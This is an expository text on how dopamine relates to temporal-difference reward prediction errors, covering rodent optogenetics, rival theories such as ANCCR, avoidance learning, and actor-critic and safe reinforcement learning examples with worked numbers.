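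Later work tested the match more closely. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task in which monkeys went through several steps, each with a different chance of reward, and reports that the size of the dopamine responses followed the calculated TD error from step to step. In people, Klein-Flügge, Hunt and colleagues (2011) used brain imaging and found that activity in the VTA also fitted the TD predictions (*Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum*). Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine from the VTA, did not fit them. It varied with the timing of the reward, which mattered for the task, but not with the reward's size.

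Recordings and brain scans can't establish that dopamine causes learning. For that, researchers have to produce or suppress the signal themselves.

### Rats that would not work for the cue

Optogenetics makes this possible. Researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on through an optical fibre in the brain. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, used it on dopamine neurons in the VTA of rats. A transient is a brief burst of activity. A model-free learner, such as the critic in the TD examples, stores how good a cue is but not what the cue leads to. If a burst acts as the prediction error in such a learner, a cue that comes just before it should gain value, and the rat should work for that cue.

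The first experiment used blocking. Eight rats had light-sensitive dopamine neurons, and eight control rats did not. Sharpe's team first presented all the rats with cue A followed by cue X, without food. They then presented a new cue, C, together with A, and X still followed. Rats normally learn little about C in this arrangement because A already predicts X, so X is no surprise. To replace the missing surprise, the team set off one second of dopamine activity just as X began. For comparison, they presented another new cue, D, with A on some trials, but delivered the stimulation at least two minutes after those trials ended. Over the next four days, X came with sugar pellets.

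The rats then got two levers, one that turned on C for two seconds and one that turned on D. The stimulated rats pressed both levers as rarely as the controls did, though in another test they pressed for X, which had come with food. The burst had given C no measurable value. But the stimulated rats spent more time at the food port when C came on by itself than when D came on. They seem to have learned that C leads to X and then inferred that food might follow.

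In a second experiment, with 14 rats in each group, a burst came at the start of cue B in 12 pairings of A with B. B was then paired with food. Rats normally go to the food port when they later encounter A, but they do so less after too many pairings of A with B, apparently because they come to treat "B after A" as a different event from B alone. The stimulated rats already went less often, as if they had been given too many pairings. If the bursts had added value, the rats would have gone more often.

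In the third experiment, each rat had 280 trials in which a burst followed cue X, which is enough to build up value even if learning is slow. If the brain treated each burst as a reward of 1, a learning rate of only 0.01 would have added about $1 - 0.99^{280} \approx 0.94$ to X's value. The stimulated rats were faster than the controls to learn which sequences of cues led to food, but they pressed no more for X.

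The weakness of these experiments is their size. The third had only six rats in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. In the first two, the p-values for the key results were only just under the usual threshold ($p = 0.041$ and $p = 0.038$). Equipment failure is unlikely to explain the results, since rats from the first experiment later pressed a lever that stimulated their dopamine neurons directly.

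Other experiments also suggest that dopamine seems to help animals learn what comes next, whether or not it is good. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after a reward rather than before it. Animals normally learn from this order too, but they didn't when the researchers silenced their VTA dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured natural dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cue follows which. The release tracked the rats' errors in predicting those cues, and later their errors in predicting reward.

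### Mice that worked for a tone

Five years after Sharpe's experiments, a team at Princeton reported a seemingly opposite result in the preprint *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025). Mice turned a small wheel to the left or right. One direction produced a short tone 70% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the odds swapped without warning. After the tone, a mouse had one second to lick a dry spout, and a lick set off one second of stimulation in the VTA. The mice got no food or drink for their choices, yet they kept track of which direction was better.

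The mice seem to have been working for the tone. When a mouse heard it but didn't lick, it got no stimulation, yet it was just as likely to repeat its choice on the next trial as it was after getting stimulation. In the sessions where the mice chose best, they tended to collect the stimulation less often. The team then fitted a learning model to the choices, setting the value of the tone plus stimulation to 1. The estimated value of the tone without stimulation was also very close to 1.

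The mice decided when to lick, so those trials might have differed in other ways. In a further test that avoids this problem, six other mice heard the tone and received the stimulation at the same moment, right after their choice. The mice did much worse when the experimenters removed the tone but kept the stimulation.

The team also recorded from 5,109 neurons in the striatum of eight mice. VTA dopamine neurons send most of their fibres to one part of the striatum, the nucleus accumbens. There, 55.9% of neurons responded to the tone, but only 13.6% reflected the value of turning left or right. In another part of the striatum, which gets little dopamine from the VTA, 27.3% of neurons reflected the values of the two actions. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that dopamine first makes the tone valuable, and that the tone then reinforces the turn of the wheel. On this account, the tone is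 a secondary reinforcer.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

The results are compatible because different events followed the cues. In Sharpe's experiments, a second cue followed the first, and the dopamine burst came when the second cue began, so the rat had an outside event to learn about. For the mice, only the stimulation followed the tone. The mice also had far more practice, with more than 500 trials in an average session.

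Sharpe and colleagues anticipated a result like this. They cite an earlier experiment in which animals would work for a cue after it had been paired directly with dopamine stimulation many times, with no other obvious event. They suggest that brief bursts tied to outside events help an animal learn how those events are connected, while longer or less structured release can give cues value. This might also explain why people come to value whatever is around when they take addictive drugs, which raise dopamine for a long time.

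The TD rule doesn't contain that distinction, so it shouldn't matter whether another cue appears at the same time as the error. Sharpe's results are therefore a problem for the claim that a dopamine burst is a TD error, even though the mouse study doesn't contradict them.

The mouse study is mixed evidence for TD learning. It is strong evidence that a cue can gain value through dopamine and then reinforce an action. But in the actor–critic design, the error also strengthens the action directly, so if VTA stimulation were that error, the mice should have learned to turn the wheel without the tone. Sharpe's rats pressed a lever for stimulation alone, which is odd given that the mice needed the tone. Perhaps the feel and sound of the lever replaced the tone, but neither team tested this. The stimulation in such experiments can also be stronger than anything natural, although Dudman's *Dissociable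 contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* reports that bursts of natural size at the time of a reward can be enough to reinforce reward-seeking.

### Looking back from the reward

Sharpe's experiments raise questions about what dopamine bursts teach an animal. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, question whether dopamine signals prediction errors at all. In TD learning, an animal meets a cue and predicts what will follow. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, they propose that the animal instead waits until something important happens and then searches its memory for what came before. This should take less effort, because rewards are much rarer than sights and sounds.

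An animal can turn such memories into a forecast with Bayes' rule. Suppose a mouse gets 10 drops of sugar water and remembers a tone before 9 of them. If it heard 30 tones altogether, the chance that a tone leads to sugar is

$$P(\text{sugar} \mid \text{tone}) = P(\text{tone} \mid \text{sugar}) \times \frac{\text{number of drops}}{\text{number of tones}} = 0.9 \times \frac{10}{30} = 0.3$$

The full model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), also subtracts how often the tone would come before sugar by chance. In ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause. The model reproduces blocking and many older dopamine findings, so they can't be used to distinguish the theories. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of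 mice.

The simplest test used mice that had never taken part in an experiment. They received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. Under the TD account, the first drops should produce the largest dopamine response because they are the most surprising. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests they didn't need time to learn that sugar is good.

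In another test, on extinction, a tone that used to come before sugar now came alone. The mice soon stopped licking when they heard it, but their dopamine response to it remained well above zero long afterwards. A simple TD learner can't produce this, because the same value determines both its behaviour and its error. ANCCR can, because the mouse's memory of what came before past rewards doesn't change while there are no new rewards.

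The team also lengthened the wait between a tone and sugar from 3 seconds to 9. The mice quickly adjusted their licking. The tone's value should fall in a TD learner, which now discounts the sugar over a longer delay, but the dopamine response to the tone hardly changed.

Some of the other tests count less against TD learning in general, because its prediction depends on what the learner remembers. In one, a second tone sometimes came while the mouse was still waiting for the sugar signalled by the first. The TD model that Jeong and colleagues used starts over at the second tone, so it predicts a dip in dopamine because the sugar now seems further away. The mice showed a small rise instead. But a TD learner that remembered both tones would expect two drops of sugar, so it should also produce a rise.

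Defenders of TD learning have pursued this idea. Qian, Burrell and colleagues gave animals extra rewards between the usual pairings of a cue and a reward. If an animal learns by looking back, every reward without the cue before it should weaken the link between cue and reward. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened the link more than extra rewards with a cue of their own. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in Nature Neuroscience, concludes that dopamine responses follow TD errors after all, if one calculates the errors from what the animal believes about its situation.

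*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward-looking model against this result. If two cues come before the same reward, an animal may start to treat them as the same kind of cue. Every reward would then still follow a cue of that kind, which would protect the original link. This is plausible, but both sides now explain the data with an extra assumption about the animal's mind. These assumptions need to be tested separately, because otherwise almost any result could fit either theory.

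Another way to defend the standard model is to look for a circuit that could calculate TD errors. According to *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, such a circuit has to compare estimates of value at neighbouring moments and respond to the change. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that the researchers replaced natural rewards with stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and writes that the finding strengthens the standard model. A brain with such a circuit could still use dopamine in other ways, so the circuit's existence wouldn't by itself refute Sharpe or Namboodiri.

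### Why does dopamine rise on the way to a reward?

Dopamine sometimes climbs slowly as an animal approaches a reward, rather than coming in a burst. Neuroscientists call this a ramp, and it is hard for the TD account to explain. Suppose the last three steps before a reward have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The value rises at each step, but the error is $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$ at the first step and $0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$ at the second. A well-trained animal should therefore show a flat signal, but a ramp looks more like value than error.

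*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) offered an early explanation for the ramp in dopamine firing before an uncertain reward. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. When rewards are uncertain, positive and negative errors both keep occurring. When the firing is averaged over many trials, the large rises outweigh the small dips, and the average climbs towards the time of the reward. This can't explain a ramp that occurs within a single trial.

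The TD rule allows real ramps if the animal's estimates climb more steeply than the discount factor implies. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the errors are $0.9 \times 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.13$ and $0.9 \times 1 - 0.7 = 0.2$, so the error ramps up. But learning should gradually remove such errors, so anyone defending the TD account has to explain what keeps the estimates wrong.

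Any explanation of dopamine ramps also has to account for when they occur. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found them in mice only when the pause between trials was short compared with the trial. An animal approaching the same reward in the same way can therefore show a ramp in one experiment and not in another, which may partly explain why laboratories have disagreed about ramps.

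### Threat, novelty and movement

The TD error covers punishment as well as reward, so an unexpected puff of air should produce a dip in dopamine activity. Schultz and colleagues found only that unpleasant events, such as an air puff to the hand or salt water in the mouth, didn't cause the usual bursts, and that very few neurons responded to cues for them. They thought another system might handle punishment. Later studies have disagreed. Some found a full prediction error for unpleasant events, and others found none. The result seems to depend on the part of the striatum, the kind of event and whether the animal can escape. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, studied mice that had to get water while a "monster" object threatened them. If dopamine in two parts of the striatum contributes differently to the decision, as they argue, then the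 whole brain can't be sharing a single error signal.

New things also trigger dopamine release, even when they predict nothing. Schultz noticed that the response usually lasted only a few presentations. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found the same in mice. Neutral cues evoked dopamine at first, and the response sank to baseline as the cues became familiar. A defender of the theory could say that novelty is itself a small reward, which would fit the evidence that curiosity is innate. But this makes the theory harder to test, since one could explain any unexpected burst by adding another reward.

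Dopamine signals related to movement are harder to explain as reward prediction errors. Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019), in *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, tried to explain these signals in mice as prediction errors for particular actions, but rejected the idea because the signals depended on which way the mouse moved, regardless of the error. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes another type of error, found in the tail of the striatum. It reflects how unexpected a movement is, and strengthens the habit of making that movement after a particular sound. This signal couldn't teach mice to seek reward by itself, but it helped to stabilize associations they had learned with the help of ordinary reward errors.

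The most recent case is weaker evidence against TD learning than it first appears. In *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value*, Brown, Zi and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine across the whole striatum while mice moved towards or away from a goal. When a visual cue appeared, dopamine rose if the mouse was on course and fell if it was moving away, and the effect was larger when the mouse moved faster. Mark Howe, who led the work, calls this "a guidance signal" in Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*.

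A TD learner should also respond to its direction of travel. If it moves from a place with a value of 0.5 to one with a value of 0.6, the error is $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.04$. If it moves to one with a value of 0.4 instead, the error is $-0.14$. The 1997 paper included a simulated creature whose error rose when it looked towards the richest of three coloured blocks and fell when it looked away. Brown and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning program reproduces both the trajectory signal and the ordinary response to valuable cues. But the program needs different information for each, and in the mice the two signals peaked in different places and at different times. Howe's team doesn't yet know whether mice need the trajectory signal for learning, steering or both.

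### Is dopamine the TD error?

The claim that brains learn values from prediction errors is better supported than ANCCR, but it isn't yet proven. Blocking and Kehoe's rabbit experiments supported it before anyone compared dopamine with the TD error, so it doesn't depend on dopamine alone. Dopamine recordings later showed a signal with the right timing and, in some tasks, the right size. ANCCR is a serious rival because it explains many of the same facts without prediction errors. But its best evidence so far concerns dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, and the dispute over Qian's experiment remains open.

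The stronger claim, that dopamine is the TD error, is probably false in general. Dopamine also responds to errors about neutral cues and to movements, and its role varies between parts of the striatum. Sharpe's rats learned from dopamine bursts without coming to value the cue. It is still reasonable to say that many dopamine neurons behave much like the TD error when a reward is at stake. For example, in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) found that dopamine activity in three parts of the striatum seemed to mix value, confidence and feedback. They modelled the activity in each part as a separate TD error.

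Secondary reinforcement doesn't depend on the stronger claim being true. The Princeton mice turned the wheel hundreds of times a session to hear a tone that had been paired only with dopamine stimulation, never with food or water.

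## How does an agent learn to avoid harm before it happens?

An animal will keep avoiding a shock even though, unlike an animal working for food, it gets nothing each time it succeeds. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes an early experiment on this problem by Vladimir Bekhterev, one of Pavlov's rivals, which John Watson later brought into American psychology. A volunteer rests a hand on two electrodes, one under the palm and one under a finger. A bell rings, and a mild shock follows two seconds later. Lifting the finger breaks the circuit. At first the volunteer lifts it when the shock arrives, but within a few trials the volunteer lifts it at the bell and avoids the shock.

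Bekhterev and Watson treated this movement as a conditioned reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. But as Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidance learning*, Pavlov's dogs got their food whether they salivated or not, whereas lifting the finger cancels the shock. That makes it look like instrumental learning, which needs a reinforcer. The obvious candidate is the missing shock, but behaviourists couldn't accept an event that hasn't happened as a cause. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's role in defence, adds that shocks are absent nearly all the time, so if their absence strengthened behaviour, it would strengthen whatever the animal happened to be doing.

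Learning to escape pain is easier to explain than learning to avoid it, because the end of the pain reinforces whatever stopped it. Avoidance doesn't always require an action. Rats prefer dark places, but a rat that was shocked in the dark half of a box will stay in the bright half.

### Running from the warning

In 1947 Orval Mowrer proposed an answer that psychologists call two-factor theory. An animal first learns by classical conditioning to fear a warning signal. Then anything it does to escape the signal or turn it off reduces its fear, and the relief reinforces the act. According to Mowrer, a dog that jumps over a barrier when a buzzer sounds is escaping the buzzer it hears now, and it avoids the later shock only as a by-product.

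Two-factor theory was elegant because it explained avoidance with two kinds of learning that psychologists already accepted. It also influenced exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly faces a feared object or situation. Therapists often have the patient stay until the fear subsides, because the theory implies that a patient who leaves while still afraid is rewarded for leaving.

The theory also implies that an animal without fear should stop avoiding. Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne found in 1953 that dogs went on jumping long after they had stopped showing signs of fear. In a related experiment that Krypotos and colleagues describe, Solomon's team taught dogs to jump at a buzzer and then sounded it repeatedly without a shock, which normally extinguishes fear. The dogs kept jumping long after the shock device was turned off. In 1963, Leon Kamin, C. J. Brimer and Abraham Black measured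 rats' fear by how much the warning signal disrupted their lever pressing for food. After long avoidance training, the signal disrupted the pressing less, but the rats avoided as reliably as ever.

Evidence from therapy supports the same conclusion. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about as much when they ended a session while still very afraid as when they waited for their fear to fall.

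According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, defenders of two-factor theory replied that fear is best defined as a central state or an expectation, rather than by bodily signs such as trembling or a fast heartbeat. This fits experiments in which animals still learned avoidance after researchers blocked the nerves that carry those signs. It also helps explain how rats can learn to avoid shocks that come at regular intervals without a warning signal, since the passing of time could itself be a warning. But if fear is an expectation that nobody can see, it is hard to test whether a dog that jumps calmly is afraid.

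### How a jump can be worth 0.875

*A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) applies TD learning to avoidance. The actor–critic design keeps Mowrer's two factors without requiring fear to last. The critic learns how bad the warning is, as in classical conditioning, and the actor learns what to do about it.

Suppose a buzzer sounds and a dog can stay or jump to a safe place. A shock has a reward of −1, safety has a value of 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first three trials the dog stays and receives a shock. The value of the buzzer falls from 0 to −0.5, then to −0.75 and −0.875. On the fourth trial the dog jumps. Nothing pleasant happens, but the TD error is

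$$\delta = 0 + \gamma \times 0 - (-0.875) = +0.875$$

The dog expected something bad and didn't get it. This improvement strengthens the jump almost as much as a reward of 1 would have. The table also gives the chance that the dog will jump next time, calculated with the actor's rule from the lever example and starting from an even chance.

| Trial | What happens | Error | Value of buzzer afterwards | Chance of jumping afterwards |
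|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays, shock | −1 | −0.5 | 56% |
| 2 | Stays, shock | −0.5 | −0.75 | 60% |
| 3 | Stays, shock | −0.25 | −0.875 | 61% |
| 4 | Jumps | +0.875 | −0.438 | 65% |
| 5 | Jumps | +0.438 | −0.219 | 67% |
| 6 | Jumps | +0.219 | −0.109 | 68% |
| After many jumps | Jumps | 0 | 0 | 69% |

With each success, the error halves and the buzzer becomes less frightening. The critic's new estimate is more accurate, because the buzzer no longer leads to pain if the dog always jumps when it hears it. But the actor keeps its preference for jumping. Under two-factor theory, jumping should fade once it stops reducing fear, because it is no longer reinforced. In the actor–critic design, an act fades only if it produces negative errors, and an error of 0 doesn't change the preference.

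When lever presses no longer produce food, an animal gradually stops pressing because the missing food produces negative prediction errors. An animal that has learned to avoid a shock already expects no shock when it responds, so it has no such errors to learn from, even if the experimenter disconnects the shock.

The model may also explain why Solomon's dogs kept jumping after their fear was extinguished. If the buzzer sounds when a dog has no chance to jump, its critic can learn that the buzzer is harmless while its actor learns nothing about jumping. If the shock is still connected, occasional lapses strengthen the habit. When the dog forgets to jump, it gets an error of −1, which lowers the buzzer's value back to −0.5 and raises the chance of jumping from 69% to about 75%.

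Many animals eventually stop jumping, but this simple version can't explain why. Once fear has gone and the shock is off, neither jumping nor staying produces an error, so the habit can never fade. A fuller model would need something else to wear the habit down, such as a small penalty for the effort of jumping.

*The Role of Dopamine in the Context of Aversive Stimuli* presents an alternative to fear reduction, in which the failure of an expected shock to arrive is itself the reinforcer. The two explanations give the same number in the table. The error of +0.875 is both the amount of fear that ends when the dog reaches safety and the difference between what the dog expected and what it got.

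Measurements of dopamine only partly support this account. *Safety out of control* reviews experiments in which dopamine in part of the striatum rose when rats avoided a shock and fell when they failed to. But Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues (2022) found in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction* that dopamine there did not track the value of unpleasant events or errors in predicting them.

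### Innate defences and a sense of control

Robert Bolles argued around 1970 that animals seem to learn some avoidance responses quickly only because they already make them when threatened. For example, a frightened rat readily runs but doesn't naturally press a lever.

Innate defences can even work against the animal. *Safety out of control* describes squirrel monkeys that tended to pull at their leashes after a shock, even though the experimenters had arranged for pulling to bring the next shock sooner. The monkeys could have had fewer shocks by sitting still, but apparently couldn't suppress the reaction. An actor that learned only from errors would have stopped pulling.

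People also have built-in tendencies to avoid things. Krypotos and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of two objects and gave them shocks after one of the pictures. They then detached the electrodes and asked the volunteers to make symbolic approach and avoidance movements on a screen. The volunteers were faster when they had to avoid the object paired with shocks and approach the other one than when they had to do the reverse. Their movements had no effect on shocks or on how long the pictures stayed up, so relief could not have trained the tendency.

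Learning to avoid harm also depends on whether the animal could control earlier harm. Dogs that first received shocks they could do nothing about were later slow to escape or avoid shocks in a new place, even though they now could. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. The basic actor–critic model doesn't represent whether acting is any use. One could add this, for example by having the agent estimate how much its choices affect what happens and carry that estimate to new situations.

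Avoidance also involves more than stored habit. *Safety out of control* reports an experiment by Fernando and colleagues in which rats learned to avoid shocks and then received shocks together with painkilling drugs such as morphine. Afterwards, they avoided the shocks less. This is a devaluation test with pain in place of food, and the result suggests that the rats knew what they were avoiding and how bad it was, rather than just repeating a stored preference.

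### Relief in people

In *Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans* (2004), Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of people learning that one cue predicted a second, which in turn predicted pain. The first cue was like the black square that predicted the metronome in Pavlov's laboratory. Seymour and colleagues concluded that TD learning describes how people come to predict pain in this situation. Learning to use the earliest reliable cue is useful because it leaves more time to act.

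TD learning also fits the choices people make to avoid pain, which is a different task from predicting it. Roy and colleagues (2014), in *Representation of aversive prediction errors in the human periaqueductal gray*, fitted a TD model to the choices of people learning to avoid pain and found an average learning rate of 0.63. At that rate, the most recent outcome makes up 63% of the current estimate, the one before it 23%, and the one before that 9%. The rate varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

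Relief might also be a reward in itself. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, tested this in 16 people, using money instead of pain. On some trials, volunteers chose between two pictures, one with a 60% chance of winning a dollar and the other with a 30% chance. On other trials, the two pictures offered the same odds of avoiding the loss of a dollar. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that responds to many kinds of reward, rose after both wins and avoided losses. It fell when people lost money or failed to win.

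A TD error should shrink as people learn what to expect, but this activity was about as strong in the second half of the experiment as in the first. The researchers therefore think the activity reflects the pleasure of reaching a goal. If so, successful avoidance could remain slightly rewarding forever, which would be another explanation for the dogs' persistence.

The evidence that avoiding a loss strengthens the choice that avoided it is thin. The volunteers only slightly preferred the better option on loss trials, and the preference was significant only on a one-tailed test. They also sometimes lost money, so, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't fully explain why animals keep avoiding a shock they never receive again. The scans show that one part of the brain responds similarly to avoiding a loss and to winning, but they don't show that this response strengthens the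 choice.

### Why animals seek signs of safety

Animals will work for a tone that comes on only when no shock is coming. Rigoli counts this safety signal as an acquired reward, but notes that nobody has yet established whether animals want it for itself or only for the safety it predicts.

TD learning explains at least part of the appeal of a safety signal. Suppose a rat is in a box where shocks come without warning, and being there has a value of −0.5. A tone then signals a long period without shocks, which has a value of 0. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - (-0.5) = +0.5$. It is positive because a value of 0 is much better than what the rat expected, so the rat should repeat whatever turned the tone on.

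Models make different predictions about whether the rat would also work for the tone in a place where it had never received a shock. If the critic stores a single value for each situation, the rat shouldn't, because moving from a situation with a value of 0 to another with a value of 0 produces no error. But many models, like Rescorla and Wagner's, add up the values of all the cues present. If a light that predicts a shock has a value of −1, and the light and tone together mean no shock, the tone must have a value of +1 for the total to be 0. The rat should then want the tone anywhere. An older theory by Jerzy Konorski makes a similar prediction. He thought the brain's systems for good and bad events inhibit each other, so a cue that reduces fear also reduces the inhibition of the reward system.

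Safety signals can also keep avoidance going. Removing the signal can make females, but not males, stop avoiding sooner once the danger has passed. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* describes a computer model of this finding, and the simulations suggest that the signal had been acting as a conditioned reinforcer of avoidance. Something similar may happen with people who carry a lucky charm or never leave home without medication, if the object makes them feel safe and they never learn that they would have been safe without it.

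### Is pain a fixed signal?

The examples so far give each shock a reward of −1, but the same harm doesn't always cause the same pain. Learning can reduce pain through placebo effects, as in the experiment with praise and tokens mentioned earlier. The rats that received morphine with their shocks also came to treat the shocks as less bad. Rigoli doubts, though, that experience can remove the value of an innate incentive altogether.

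The primary reinforcer in a burn is the brain's own response, rather than the heat or the damaged skin. A learner could therefore hold on to a belief that began as a mistake, if expecting relief reduces the pain and the reduced pain then confirms the expectation. Pain is still a primary reinforcer, because a newborn dislikes it without training.

People born unable to feel pain can understand that fire is dangerous, and they can see a burn or a swollen ankle. Yet many of them, particularly as children, burn themselves, bite their tongues and lips, or walk on broken bones. Damage to the skin evidently doesn't teach a child to avoid it the way pain does. The joints of people who can't feel pain also often wear out early. Most people shift their weight many times an hour because of discomfort they barely notice, but people who never feel it don't make those small adjustments.

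Other people's warnings can partly replace pain, which is why parents of children who cannot feel pain watch them so closely. But a warning is a secondary punisher, and it usually works partly because the listener has felt pain before. For a child who has never felt pain, "that will hurt" has to be linked to something else unpleasant, such as a parent's disapproval. The evidence is limited because the condition is rare and some forms of it affect other senses too.

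### The pole on the cart

A machine can learn avoidance from a signal even less informative than a shock. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson had their actor–critic program balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The program's only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track.

By the time the pole falls, the push that caused the fall may be many steps in the past, so the critic learns which positions tend to come before failure. Steep tilts get a negative value first, then the slighter tilts that lead to them. Suppose a tilted pole has a value of −0.6, a nearly upright one has a value of −0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A push that straightens the tilted pole gives an error of $0.95 \times (-0.1) + 0.6 \approx +0.51$. A push that lets a nearly upright pole tilt gives $0.95 \times (-0.6) + 0.1 = -0.47$. The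 actor gets useful feedback at nearly every step, even while the reward is still 0.

The discount factor is essential for learning to postpone the fall. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a failure ten steps away has a value of about −0.63 and one a hundred steps away about −0.006. Without discounting, if the program were certain to fail eventually, every position would have a value of −1, and a late failure would be no better than an early one.

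The pole-balancing program learned to avoid failure by failing, as Solomon's dogs learned about shocks by receiving them. This does little harm when failure means that a pole falls over, but a self-driving car can't be allowed to hit pedestrians in order to learn to avoid them.

### Separate critics for reward and danger

Most robots have a job to do besides staying safe. The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point per parcel and loses 10 for a collision. A shortcut lets it deliver one more parcel per trip but has a 5% chance of a collision. The shortcut gains 1 point and loses 0.5 on average, so the robot takes it. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot might stay in the depot to avoid any risk of a collision.

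In safe reinforcement learning, engineers often keep harm out of the reward altogether. They record it as a separate number, called a cost, and train a second critic to predict the total future cost. The actor then has to solve

$$\text{maximise } V_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C \le d$$

where $V_R$ is the expected reward, $V_C$ is the expected cost, and $d$ is the most cost that the engineers will accept. They can now say what they mean, for example no more than one collision per hundred trips, without deciding how many parcels a collision is worth.

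A common way to train the actor is to have it maximize $V_R - \lambda V_C$ while the program adjusts the weight $\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one for eligibility traces.) The program raises the weight when the robot has more collisions than the limit allows and lowers it when the robot has fewer. With a cost of 1 per collision, the shortcut gains 1 point and has an expected cost of 0.05, so the robot prefers it as long as $\lambda$ is below 20. Always taking the shortcut would cause five collisions per hundred trips, so the program would raise $\lambda$ past 20 and the robot would stop taking it.

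The limit applies only to the average. If the ordinary route is perfectly safe, the robot can take the shortcut on one trip in five and still have only one collision per hundred trips. It may also exceed the limit many times while it is learning. The cost critic has to learn from collisions, so it learns less when they are rare. If it underestimates the danger of a manoeuvre, that is a serious problem, because the actor will favour that manoeuvre.

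Brains may partly separate predictions of reward from predictions of punishment. In Kim's experiment, activity in the ventral striatum tracked errors in predicting monetary wins, while activity in the insula and several other regions tracked errors in predicting losses. But earlier studies found that the ventral striatum also tracked errors in predicting pain. Kim and colleagues suggest that losing money, a secondary punisher, may affect this region differently from pain.

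### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March called this kind of mistake the hot-stove effect. An agent that overestimates a danger stays away from it, so it never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. If it underestimates the danger, it goes back and soon discovers the error.

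This happens even to a learner that isn't especially fearful. Suppose a path gives a reward of +1 on 60% of visits and −1 on the other 40%. Its average reward is $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$, which is better than the 0 from staying at home. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for the path, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and takes the path as long as its estimate is at least 0. After one good visit, the estimate is +0.5. If the next visit is bad, the estimate falls to $0.5 + 0.5 \times (-1 - 0.5) = -0.25$, and the agent never returns. At this learning rate, a single bad visit always makes the estimate negative, however many good ones came before. After ten chances to visit, more than 99% of such agents have given up the better option.

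A lower learning rate would help by making one bad day count for less. The agent could also occasionally visit places it has learned to avoid. Reinforcement-learning programs often do this by choosing some actions at random, but random choices are risky near a cliff.

Solomon's dogs show a less obvious form of the same problem. Their fear had faded, so they weren't overestimating the danger of the buzzer. But as long as they jumped every time, they couldn't discover that staying had become safe. Clinicians see something similar in anxiety. Someone who avoids parties for fear of embarrassment has few chances to find out that parties usually go well. Generalisation can make this worse, because someone who avoids every dog after one bite loses the chance to learn from any of them. In *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, Norbury, Robbins and Seymour note that people normally learn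 to avoid many threats from a few examples, but that researchers have linked excessive generalisation to several psychological disorders.

### Learning without getting hurt

An agent can most reliably avoid the hot-stove effect by getting the missing information from sources other than its own injuries. In nature this is often the only way, because an animal may not survive its first encounter with a predator. Krypotos and colleagues point out that people can learn to fear dogs by watching someone who is afraid of them, or just by hearing that dogs attack people. Patients with severe avoidance don't always report a frightening event that started it.

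Fear can also spread between stimuli that a person has learned to group together. In an experiment by Augustson and Dougher, volunteers learned to sort eight arbitrary stimuli into two groups of four. The experimenters then paired one member of the first group with a shock and let the volunteers avoid shocks by pressing a button. The volunteers also pressed the button for other members of that group, which had never come with a shock and were connected to the shocked one only by the learned grouping.

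Engineers use similar methods. If an agent has a model of what its actions lead to, it can simulate a dangerous action and calculate a TD error from the predicted outcome. A driving program can also start by learning from recordings of human drivers, or crash thousands of times in a simulator before it drives on a real street.

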